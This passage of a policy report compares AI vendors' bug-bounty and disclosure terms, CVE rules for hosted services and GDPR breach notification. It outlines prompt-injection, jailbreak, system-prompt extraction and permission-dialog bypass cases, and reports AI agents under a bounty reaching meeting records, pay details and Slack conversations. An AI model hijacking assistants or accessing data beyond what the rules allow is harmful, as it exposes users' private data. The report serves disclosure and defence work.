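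The terms also differ in what they promise researchers. In this table, "safe harbour" means a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

| Vendor and date of terms | First reply | Safe harbour | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | "Prompt", with no number of days | Yes, and OpenAI authorises the testing | When OpenAI agrees, which it aims to do within 90 days of the report |
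| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | Within three business days | Yes | After written confirmation, with no time limit |
| Microsoft, 20 October 2026 | No time given | In a separate document | Under Microsoft's separate disclosure policy |
| Meta, undated | Confirmation on submission; no deadline for a further reply | Yes, and Meta authorises the testing | After a "reasonable time" |
| xAI, expired 7 June 2026 | No time given | None in the contact file | No terms in the contact file |

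Google has long promised researchers a prompt response and asked for reasonable advance notice before they publish.

Authorisation protects a researcher more than a promise not to sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a security test can look like unauthorised access. Meta's *Terms & conditions* grant authorisation under the act and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sues over work that followed the rules, Meta will make it known that it had authorised the work. Anthropic promises only not to take legal action itself, which wouldn't stop a prosecutor or another company whose data the researcher had accessed. xAI's file contains no such protection, and it limits the damages a researcher can recover from xAI to $200.

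Meta and Anthropic each reserve the sole right to decide whether a researcher kept to the rules, so the company that a finding may embarrass also judges the person who made it. In October 2026 Anthropic disagreed with Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, over whether Cathedral had kept to the rules. Cathedral had run AI agents under Anthropic's bounty programme and within 12 hours had found a way into internal systems through third-party business software. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Washington Post's coverage, the agents reached meeting records, pay details and Slack conversations, but not customers' exchanges with Claude.

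Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, failing to disclose everything it had done, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Anthropic's rules tell researchers to avoid the content of communications unless they come across it by accident, and access to Slack conversations is hard to reconcile with that rule. But a researcher who looks at nothing may struggle to show how serious a flaw is. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Outsiders would need the logs to determine whether Cathedral disclosed everything it had done.

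Rules about other people's data also affect anyone who reports a cross-user leak. OpenAI's 2024 rules require a researcher who finds such data to stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy. Meta asks for a full description of the information before the researcher deletes it. The vendor may need the exact text to find its source, so a researcher who deletes the data before reporting it, even out of courtesy, destroys the best evidence.

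**Delays before publication** cause much of the remaining friction. Rehberger published the gaps in ChatGPT's address check without knowing whether OpenAI had closed them. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but its rule has no time limit and forbids telling "a third party" as well as the public. Read literally, the rule prevents a researcher with a stalled report from asking a national coordinator for help. Meta sets a 90-day limit, with some exceptions, when it reports flaws in other companies' products, but no such limit for flaws in its own.

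Vendors of installed software have a good reason to ask for more time before a flaw is made public, since their customers remain exposed until they install the update. Users of a hosted assistant don't have to install anything, so once the vendor has repaired its servers, it has little reason to keep the flaw secret unless other companies have the same one.

### When a model's behaviour counts as a flaw

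The stored-file fault would cause little argument at any of these vendors, because the server failed to enforce a rule and an engineer can add the missing check. Vendors disagree much more about faults in the model's own behavior.

In its 2024 rules, OpenAI said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research, so it directed reports of them to a feedback form, where its researchers could use them to improve the model. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security flaws, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which often belong to useful features that Google would rather protect than switch off. SecurityWeek reports that Google directs people with content problems to the feedback tools in each product and wants to know which model they used and in what context.

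Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), harmful content and hallucinations at a separate email address. It also runs a bounty program for model safety, which researchers must apply to join. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, every participant must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

These reasons make sense for a model that swears at a user. They are less convincing for prompt injection that carries data from one conversation to another, because ordinary software can often block the transfer. OpenAI treated Rehberger's 2024 memory report as a model safety issue, but a software update later stopped the macOS app from leaking data, even though the model remained vulnerable to prompt injection.

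Rehberger had a similar dispute with xAI over its assistant, Grok. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes Rehberger's complaint that xAI asked him questions for weeks and then closed every report as "Informational", a rating for which xAI pays nothing. Willison thought xAI was not taking the problem seriously.

Since then, several vendors have started to judge an injection by its effect. Microsoft has the clearest test. Its severity ratings depend on whether the attacker gets another user's data or acts on that user's behalf. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme for safety problems, and its staff can move a report between the two programmes. Meta's *Payout guidelines* include a category called "prompt smuggling".

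| Vendor and date of terms | An injection that takes another user's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 25 March 2026 | Belongs in the safety bounty if it hijacks the victim's agent at least half the time; access beyond a user's permissions belongs in the security bounty |
| Anthropic, 7 May 2026 | The policy doesn't name prompt injection; it excludes issues with "model content and responses" |
| Google, October 2025 | Eligible if it leaks sensitive data without approval, changes the victim's account or data, or persistently manipulates the victim's AI environment |
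| Microsoft, undated severity ratings | Critical if the victim does nothing; Important if the victim has to click |
| Meta, undated | Meta accepts privacy and security flaws in its language models; "prompt smuggling" pays up to $5,000 |
| xAI, expired 7 June 2026 | The contact file sends prompt injection to the safety team, whatever its effect |

Google's wording about persistent manipulation fits a planted memory well, even if the memory never causes a data leak. Microsoft excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, which is sensible because people can already give their own assistant bad instructions.

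Microsoft still pays less for these attacks than for conventional ones. A complete report of a Critical flaw earns up to $8,000 if the researcher manipulated the model's responses and up to $20,000 if the fault was improper access control, though the victim may lose the same emails either way. The gap is larger in Meta's guidelines, which list up to $130,000 for access to private user content, apparently in the same group of AI payouts as the $5,000 for prompt smuggling. A researcher who uses an injection to read someone's chats would want Meta to classify the report by the result.

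OpenAI's 50% threshold keeps out reports of one-off accidents, and it gives reviewers something they can test. However, an attacker doesn't need an attack to work half the time. Suppose a malicious email hijacks an assistant on 40% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends the same person five such emails succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)^5 ≈ 92%

OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a reviewer should make. If an attack works exactly half the time and the reviewer tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance of fewer than five successes, so the reviewer could reject an attack that qualifies. A better threshold for data theft would account for how often an attacker can repeat the attempt and how much each success reveals.

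Anthropic's terms are the least clear about whether an injection that makes Claude send a file to a stranger is in scope. They describe a programme for infrastructure and code, and such an injection involves both the model's response and the software that carried it out. Anthropic does treat some cases of this kind as vulnerabilities. It welcomes reports of ways to bypass the dialog in which Claude Code asks permission to run a command, though it warns that it is working on a broader fix and will probably close many of these reports as duplicates.

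In another 2026 dispute, Anthropic decided that a finding about Claude Cowork was not a security issue because the attack required prior access to the user's machine. Vendors commonly reason this way because someone who already controls a computer can usually read its files and record its keystrokes without an assistant. The argument is weaker if the assistant gives the intruder something extra, such as a way into connected accounts or an instruction that survives after the owner cleans the machine. A reviewer therefore has to compare what the intruder could do before and after the attack.

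Bug bounty programs disagree about what counts as a security flaw. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* separates AI security, which concerns technical weaknesses, from AI safety, and lists system prompt leaks under security. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, while 0DIN, an independent bounty that pays for flaws in many companies' models, offers $100 for a system prompt extraction.

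### Proposals for a common system

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, a group of more than 30 specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposed a way to handle all these reports together. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, uses "flaw" for both security holes and undesired model behaviour, so a reporter wouldn't have to decide which she had found.

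They propose a standard report that would record the system and its version, the session, the time, what happened, which policy the behaviour violated, and how serious and common the problem seems. Researchers would follow shared rules of engagement. Vendors would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and give legal safe harbour to people who test models in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern.

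The last proposal addresses a problem in many of the incidents described earlier, where the person reporting a flaw may not know which company is responsible. Google's proxies caused the September 2025 fault in Vertex AI, which delivered Claude's replies to the wrong requests. A developer who noticed might well have written to Anthropic, whose *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that other companies run. Fahey's cache finding involved both a gateway and the providers behind it. Microsoft asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a Copilot user can hardly tell whether Microsoft's software or OpenAI's model produced a strange reply.

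One argument against a single system is that the coordination centre would hold details of unrepaired flaws in many products, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. The centre could also fill up with complaints about rude or mistaken answers, so the few reports of real leaks might wait longer than they do now. Separate queues for urgent reports would reduce that risk, but somebody would still have to decide which reports qualify, so the question of scope would remain.

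Adoption since March 2025 has been partial. The most direct step on safe harbour came from the platform HackerOne, whose *Safe Harbor* now offers vendors one statement for conventional security research and another for research on AI systems. Vendors choose whether to adopt them, and the fields for both are empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. Anthropic's own safe harbour covers only research that follows its policy, and the 2025 version puts adversarial testing of its models out of scope. Researchers who study jailbreaks on Claude therefore have less certain protection than those who look for missing ownership checks.

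OpenAI's safety bounty moves towards the broader scope that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It pays for reports of some model behaviour that doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability, and it follows the security programme's rules with some additions, as SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI's announcement doesn't credit their paper, and OpenAI had already extended safe harbour to research on model issues by July 2024. The new bounty still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns.

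Vendors have made less progress on a common form for reports. Microsoft asks for a conversation identifier, xAI for a severity score in a standard notation, and Anthropic for steps and a working proof of concept. A researcher who finds the same injection in three vendors' assistants has to write three reports. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic instructs researchers to report separately to each organisation.

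None of the six vendors' terms provide for sending reports to a shared centre for AI flaws. Existing coordinators have taken on some of the work. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a note about two jailbreak techniques that worked on assistants from several companies. 0DIN also accepts reports about many vendors' models, but it is a bounty that sets its own prices according to what a flaw does to the model. It pays up to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety rules and $15,000 for extracting its weights. A person who has received somebody else's conversation would still have to work out which company to tell.

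## What vendors publish after a fix

Vendors of installed software have to announce security fixes, because customers stay exposed until they update. For example, a flaw in Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit, which developers build into their own programs, gave an assistant's memory files loose default permissions. CVELogic lists the flaw as present from version 0.79.0 until version 0.91.1, so each developer had to install the newer version.

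According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022), its engineers release a fix into a cloud service as soon as they have tested it, and customers typically don't have to do anything. OpenAI blocked Parameter's attack on ChatGPT this way in October 2026, immediately protecting even users who had never heard of the attack.

Those users may still need to know what happened before the fix, because it would not recover any private chats that somebody had already used the flaw to copy. Security Point Break (2026) makes a similar point about companies that rent cloud services. Their security staff can't apply the patch themselves and have to trust the vendor's fix, but they still audit logs and review settings to find out whether the flaw exposed their data. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account has hardly any logs to audit and depends on what others publish.

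### What each kind of notice tells a user

When a vendor says it has "fixed an issue", users would want to know which feature had the fault, on which dates, what kind of data it exposed and whether theirs was included. A single form of publication usually doesn't cover all of this.

A status-page entry mainly reports whether the service is working. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that a misconfigured network rule sent much of its chat API's traffic to the wrong internal service for 13 minutes on 24 June 2025. Most requests failed. The notice gives the times, the cause and the new safeguards, but does not mention whether the wrong service kept any of the text it received. There may have been nothing to report, but customers couldn't tell from the notice.

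A security advisory describes a flaw and its possible effects. On 30 September 2025 Google Cloud announced that it had fixed flaws in Looker Studio, a tool for building reports from data. The flaws had allowed unauthorised access to data through shared reports and several other features. Google rated them high in severity, credited an outside researcher with reporting them, and wrote that it had found no evidence of exploitation. The value of that finding depends on how much Google's logs would have recorded, which Google did not disclose in the advisory.

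A post-mortem goes further into causes and numbers. OpenAI published one after the March 2023 fault, and Anthropic published one about the bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. One of the bugs, a routing error, initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server while the bug lasted. A vendor should count people as well as requests, because a real leak described only as a share of requests could sound far smaller than it was.

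A direct notice is the most useful form of disclosure for the person affected, and the law sometimes requires one. *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* describes the service Microsoft uses to send its Azure cloud customers messages about vulnerabilities. A chat vendor could email affected users or message them in the app, but it can identify them only if its logs record whose data was exposed.

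A researcher's article is often the best explanation of the mechanism, and sometimes the only account, but an outsider can't tell how many users were affected. PromptArmor reported that the log viewer OpenAI gives developers displayed images insecurely, which could let data escape even when a developer's own app blocked such images. OpenAI's reviewers closed the report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups, and PromptArmor published it to inform OpenAI's customers. Readers therefore have PromptArmor's technical case but not OpenAI's reasons for rejecting it.

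The remaining form is a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw its own identifier. A CVE record must name an affected product, describe the flaw, give its type or cause if known, and link to a public source. It doesn't have to state how many people the flaw affected.

### CVEs for services nobody installs

The CVE catalogue developed around installed software. An earlier rule excluded flaws in services that customers don't control, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that worked with the CVE board on changing it. Microsoft followed the same principle in 2022, when Amit Yoran, then chief executive of Tenable, accused it of failing to tell customers about flaws his company had found in Azure. In The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, Yoran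 called this "a grossly irresponsible policy". Microsoft replied that it had fixed the problems and that it assigned CVEs only when customers had to act.

The rules have since changed. Identifiers are assigned by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are vendors covering their own products. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbids a CNA to decide whether to assign one solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. The rules recommend, but do not require, that a CNA publish a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act or assess the risk. A record that concerns only hosted products must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

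Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would now issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers have to do anything. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three of these CVEs from 2025, including one for a flaw in Azure Automation rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft had found all three flaws in its own testing and knew of no attacks that used them.

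Google Cloud later adopted a similar policy for critical flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. On 13 July 2026, Google Cloud published a bulletin about a missing authorisation check in three of its data products, BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise. The flaw might have let an attacker with a valid login take over another customer's repository. Google listed it as CVE-2026-14934 and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

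Google's promise covers only critical flaws in Google Cloud. That leaves out the swapped replies on Vertex AI, which Google rated as medium. It is also unclear what Google would do about a leak in the consumer Gemini app, which the Google Cloud policy doesn't cover.

OpenAI is also a CNA, but under its assignment policy of 20 November 2025, it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). It assigns them for software it distributes, such as its coding tools, if the flaw is exploitable and important. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, and it covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. A server-side leak that OpenAI's own staff found in ChatGPT would therefore fall outside the policy both because of where it occurred and because of who found it. Microsoft, by contrast, gave CVEs to three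 flaws that its own staff had found.

The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, that affected both the ChatGPT website and tools that developers install. Outside researchers showed that a malicious branch name in a code repository could make Codex run commands and expose access tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Under the CVE rules, a record for such a flaw can't carry the hosted-service tag, because some of the affected products run on users' own machines.

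Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope includes services as well as software, so it can assign CVEs for faults in the Claude chat service, but it is unclear whether it intends to. The Anthropic flaws that CVELogic describes in detail are in Claude Code and the TypeScript toolkit, both of which people install.

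A broad exception for server-side flaws comes close to what the CVE rules forbid, though OpenAI's word "generally" leaves it some room. A vendor's refusal need not be final once a flaw is public. The vendor has the first chance to assign an identifier. If it has announced in advance that it won't, declines within 72 hours or fails to answer in that time, the question passes to a "Root", an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an identifier, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. MITRE, which helps run the programme, notes that such disputes are common when a CNA assigns identifiers only above a certain level of risk, as OpenAI's policy does. Parameter could therefore seek a CVE for the ChatGPT flaw it published even if OpenAI preferred not to issue one.

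### The Requilence report

A vendor's silence can also lead a researcher to publicly report a leak that never happened. On 29 May 2025, a security researcher known as Requilence sent an encrypted report to OpenAI's disclosure address about a flaw that seemed to show responses meant for other users. Requilence received an automatic acknowledgement, wrote again on 10 June, and still heard nothing from a person.

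Requilence had been using OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe model to transcribe long audio recordings. When a recording approached the 1,500-second limit, the service sometimes returned text unrelated to the audio. This text was in several languages, covered many subjects, and read like replies from the middle of real conversations. Some of it referred to a question Requilence had never asked.

The most persuasive item was a financial analysis of an obscure company in a small country. Requilence asked ChatGPT for the same analysis with web search off, and ChatGPT replied that its training data contained no such figures. Requilence concluded that the original must have come from another user's session with web search on. The test couldn't support that conclusion, because a model can't reliably report what is in its training data and can invent the figures in a financial report.

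Requilence avoided OpenAI's bug bounty on Bugcrowd because its terms seemed to forbid any discussion of a flaw, even after a fix. On 15 July, 47 days after the first report, Requilence published a warning without steps for reproducing the problem, and advised people not to share sensitive material with OpenAI's models for now. Requilence said the warning was public because the 45 days that the CERT Coordination Center allows before disclosure had passed and users were at risk without knowing it.

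OpenAI's security team replied the next day that the fault was real but was not a leak. If a recording produced more tokens than the service could accept, the software discarded the whole input and sent the model an empty request. The model then picked a likely first token and continued from there, producing fluent text unrelated to the recording. OpenAI stated that the output contained no other user's data.

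Requilence accepted this, apologised for the mistake and added the explanation to the original warning. A second look at the financial analysis supported OpenAI's account. Most of the figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and those that Requilence checked did not match public filings or press reports. Requilence wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the fix was already live, but a member of OpenAI's security staff wrote in a public discussion that the company was still working on it.

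Requilence offered weak evidence in good faith, and OpenAI could have explained the fault in May as easily as in July. The service made the misunderstanding more likely by returning text when it should have returned an error, so a person who had supplied 25 minutes of speech had no reason to suspect that the model had received nothing.

OpenAI staff also disputed the account of the bounty's terms, replying that the company is happy for researchers to publish once it has fixed a flaw. One of them described the wording as Bugcrowd's standard terms. That may be OpenAI's practice, but researchers have to decide based on the written terms. Since August 2026, the CVE rules have partly addressed this problem by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would interfere with publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first whether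 to assign an identifier.

OpenAI's CVE policy now sets a target of three business days for acknowledging a report. Requilence had received an acknowledgement straight away, but nobody had looked at the report.

### Who published what, and when

The table below covers the main reports of specific faults in large vendors' services. In the last column, a cause counts only if the vendor explained it publicly.

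| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | First published by | Cause from vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, strangers' chat titles | Unknown | March 2023 | March 2023 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Meta AI, missing ownership check | 26 December 2024 | 24 January 2025; fully by 24 April | 2025, day unknown | Sandeep | None known |
| OpenAI embedding model, shared cache | October 2024 | Before publication, day unknown | 2025, day unknown | Gu and colleagues | None known |
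| ChatGPT, gaps in the address check | October 2024 | Unknown | 2025, day unknown | Rehberger | None known |
| OpenAI transcription, unrelated text | 29 May 2025 | By 16 July 2025, according to Requilence | 15 July 2025 | Requilence | Yes, the next day |
| Vertex AI, swapped replies | Found by Google on 23 September 2025 | 28 September 2025 | 2025, day unknown | Google Cloud | Yes |
| ChatGPT, Tenable's seven findings | Unknown | Some fixed, dates unknown | November 2025 | Tenable | None known |
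| Codex, malicious branch names | 16 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | March 2026 | Outside researchers | None known |
| ChatGPT, data sent through name lookups | Unknown | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | Check Point | None known |
| Claude, reports of swapped replies | 5 June 2026 | No leak confirmed | 5 June 2026 | Users | No |
| ChatGPT, apparent health records | Unknown | Unknown | August 2026, day unknown | Uzonyi | No |
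| ChatGPT, shared package metadata | Unknown | Before publication, day unknown | 8 September 2026 | Check Point | None known |
| ChatGPT, way around Lockdown Mode | Unknown | 18 September 2026 | November 2026 | Check Point | None known |
| ChatGPT, code in shared links | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 28 October 2026 | Parameter | None known |

The vendor published first in only two of the 14 cases, both involving faults that disrupted the service or that the vendor had found on its own. In a third case, OpenAI explained the cause after Requilence had raised an alarm. For most of the others, the public knows the cause only because an outsider identified it.

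An outsider may tell the public about a flaw that the vendor already knows about. *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (Security Point Break, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had found the problem with name lookups itself. Users learned of it from Check Point Research, 38 days after the fix, and might never have known if Check Point had not taken an interest.

The least information is public about the case of the apparent health records. According to *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), OpenAI allowed the researcher to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award, because its analysis after the fix was still under way. People whose medical files were in ChatGPT at the time could not tell from that statement whether they were affected.

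The table is strongly biased toward vendors that publish their failures or attract researchers. Eleven of its rows concern OpenAI, which runs the best-known assistant and is studied by many researchers, so the table can't show that OpenAI's service leaks more than Anthropic's or Google's. A vendor that published nothing and attracted no researchers would not appear at all.

### Whether a formal record would help

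People who want hosted services to publish every serious flaw argue first that users could act on what they learn. The table supports this for some faults. A ChatGPT subscriber in March 2023 could watch for messages from fraudsters who knew the last four digits of her card. A user who had pasted a ready-made prompt into ChatGPT before 20 February 2026 could check which files she had uploaded in that chat. But a user could do almost nothing about the shared cache, since a timing attack leaves no trace in her account.

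A CVE record would help these people only if it included details such as the nine-hour window and the affected page. The subscriber could not tell whether to worry from the words "ChatGPT" and "information exposure" alone. The rules recommend that a record mention dates and features, but only as far as needed to distinguish one flaw from another.

A public record should also let other vendors learn from a fault. OpenAI explained the cause of the March 2023 fault, and the CVE catalogue lists the flaw in the redis-py library as CVE-2023-28858, but neither prevented the similar fault in Google's proxies two and a half years later. A CVE identifier helps a company find out whether it uses the faulty library, but doesn't prompt it to look for the same kind of mistake in its own code. A good post-mortem is more useful for that.

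The case for making repeated faults visible is stronger. Four of the flaws published in 2026 were in ChatGPT's code containers or its Preview feature, and a buyer for a hospital or a law firm would want to know about that pattern. Now, only someone who has collected articles from two security companies can see it. If every vendor kept a list of its flaws, the pattern would be easy to see, but a vendor that searched harder for its own flaws would also have a longer list, and buyers might punish it for that.

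Fixing a hosted service mostly removes the danger that publication will help attackers, which is what opponents of publication worry about. In nine of the 14 cases, the fix clearly came before publication. If the fix may be incomplete, or other companies may have the same weakness, the author can withhold the exact text of the attack, as Rehberger did.

The objection that records requiring no action add noise is stronger than it was two years ago. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find vulnerabilities by itself. Security teams already have more records than they can read, and those requiring no action take attention away from the rest. But software can hide these records. Microsoft added a column and a filter to its update guide that,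 SecurityWeek notes, let users do so. The table's 14 cases in nearly four years would also add very little to a catalogue that Callahan expects to grow by more than 60,000 entries in 2026. The burden would be heavier if every website recorded every small flaw, which is a reason to limit the duty to serious ones.

Another objection is that publication could expose the victims again. None of the published accounts needed to do so. Uzonyi left out names, dates of birth and diagnoses, and Requilence at first did not name the company in the financial analysis. Vendors can likewise describe the type of data without publishing the data itself. Very small cases need more care, because even a description like "one patient's records from a clinic in Leeds" may identify somebody.

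Users don't have to do anything to repair a hosted assistant, but they often need to deal with the consequences of a failure. The argument that they have nothing to do also leaves out people who wrongly believe they need to act. Requilence's warning gave its readers reason to stop using OpenAI's models for private work. OpenAI corrected the error in a reply to Requilence and in a discussion thread, where many of those readers would never have seen it. A short entry on an official page, explaining that the text was invented and why, would have reached more of them. A formal record can also be wrong, but the CVE rules let people dispute it, and a CNA can mark it as disputed or reject it with an explanation.

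On balance, vendors should publish a record of every confirmed cross-user leak and of any other serious flaw that could have exposed conversations. A CVE identifier would be a convenient label for the record, but the advisory it refers to matters more. The CVE rules already require an advisory in some form, because a CVE record can't be the first public disclosure of a flaw.

### Publishing later, or in part

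On the day of the fix, a vendor could name the affected feature, the dates and the kind of data, then explain the cause after its engineers have checked for the same fault elsewhere. Check Point waited 38 days after the fix for name lookups and Parameter waited two days after the fix for shared links, and both still published full technical accounts. An open-ended delay like the one Uzonyi faced is harder to justify, because neither he nor the public knew when the analysis would end.

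Anthropic uses a more formal method for flaws it finds in other people's software. When it reports a flaw to the maintainers, it keeps the details private but enters a fingerprint of them in a public ledger, as explained in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. In symbols, it publishes

h = H(d)

where d is the text of the details and H is a standard function, SHA-3-512, that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can practically work backwards from h to a long and unpredictable d. When Anthropic later publishes d, anyone can compute H(d) and confirm that the details are the ones it committed to at the start. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%.

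The ledger works only if Anthropic keeps to its disclosure timetable. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined an earlier version and reported that ten findings were still secret after the 90-day window had closed, with 168 more about to reach that point. He also found it hard to tell which deadline applied, because Anthropic's policy combines the 90 days with a 45-day wait after a patch, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions.

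A chat vendor could use the same method for flaws in its own service. It would publish a fingerprint of the details when it confirmed a flaw, then reveal the details by a fixed date, such as 45 days after the repair. Outsiders could then count the flaws and see how long each one stayed secret, and the vendor couldn't quietly change its account in the meantime. It should add some random text to the details before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can work out a short description by testing guesses. Affected users would learn nothing from a fingerprint, so the vendor would still have to write to anyone whose conversations had reached a stranger.

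## When the law requires notification

The law already requires vendors to notify some of the people whose conversations were exposed to strangers. This duty depends largely on whether a fault exposed data or only could have. Parameter's attack on ChatGPT in October 2026 could have opened people's private chats, but the researchers tried it only on test accounts, so they found a vulnerability. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed users the titles of strangers' chats, which was a personal data breach.

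The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notification only for breaches. The guide *Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* defines these as breaches of security that lead to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Accidents count as well as attacks. A vendor that fixes a flaw before it exposes anyone's data does not have to notify anyone under these rules. Notification is more useful after a leak, when someone whose diagnosis has reached a stranger, for example, may need to act quickly.

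Some cases are harder to classify. The researcher who read real users' messages to expose the flaw in Chat & Ask AI meant no harm, but his access was still unauthorised. A vendor may also be unable to tell which kind of case it has, for instance if a flaw was open for a year but the logs cover only the last month.

### Who has to tell whom

Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, places the duty to notify on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it takes longer, it must explain why. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

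Article 34 also requires the controller to notify the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* describes three levels of risk. At the lowest, the controller only keeps an internal record. At the middle level it also notifies the authority, and at the highest it notifies the people affected too. The controller can skip the individual notices if encryption made the data unreadable or if later measures removed the high risk. If notifying each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

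The controller doesn't need to understand the whole fault within 72 hours, because it may supply the information in stages. An unfinished technical analysis is a poor reason to delay the first notice.

For a personal account, the chat vendor is normally the controller. When a business uses a chat service to handle its customers' data, the business is usually the controller and the vendor is its processor, which handles the data on the business's instructions. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no deadline in hours for this notice. The controller then decides whether to notify the authority and the people affected.

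Suppose a clinic uses an appointment assistant from a software company, which runs it on Vertex AI, and Google's proxies swap two replies. Google tells the software company, which tells the clinic, which tells the authority and the patient. Under European guidance, the clinic's 72-hour deadline generally starts when its processor, the software company, informs it, so the clinic could meet the deadline even if the patient learns of the leak a week after it happened. The clinic can shorten the delay with a contract that requires the software company to report leaks within a set number of hours.

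### A stranger's blood test

Suppose A and B live in the EU and have personal accounts with the same chat service. On Monday morning A asks for a soup recipe and receives blood test results with B's name on them. She reports it at once. The vendor's staff search the logs, and at 4 p.m. on Tuesday they find the same text in a file B had uploaded.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The board allows a short investigation first. On that reading, the 72 hours run from 4 p.m. on Tuesday to 4 p.m. on Friday. The vendor can't gain time by leaving A's report unread, because the board expects the investigation to start promptly. Requilence waited 47 days for a person at OpenAI to respond to a report that turned out not to concern a leak. A similar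 delay over a real leak would be hard to defend.

The vendor should notify both the authority and B. The GDPR gives health data special protection, the results carry B's name, and the vendor can't check whether A has kept a copy. With other text, the answer could change:

| What A received | Notice to the authority | Notice to B |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with B's name | Yes | Yes |
| Test results with B's clinic and date of birth, but no name | Yes | Probably, because the details may identify her |
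| Only the chat title "Birthday ideas" | Probably not, but the vendor must record the breach | No |
| Results that the model invented | No, because no customer's data escaped | No |

The last row shows why outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI owed anyone a notice after the 2026 report of health records in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not confirm that the text belonged to a real user.

### The Italian case

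OpenAI met the 72-hour limit in March 2023, but Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, decided that it had notified the wrong authority. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a user reported the fault on 20 March. On 23 March OpenAI notified the Irish authority and included the number of people potentially affected in each EU country, 440 of them in Italy. It wrote to all of those users the next day.

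OpenAI was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Italian regulator, the Garante, learned of the breach from the press. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing data about people in Italy, and on 11 April it conditionally suspended the ban.

A company with a main establishment in the EU deals mostly with one lead authority under the one-stop-shop mechanism. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach occurred, so the Garante concluded that it should have notified the authority in every country with affected users, and had broken Article 33 by not notifying Italy's. The mistake is understandable, because the European Data Protection Board didn't finalise its guidance on this point until 28 March, five days after OpenAI's notice.

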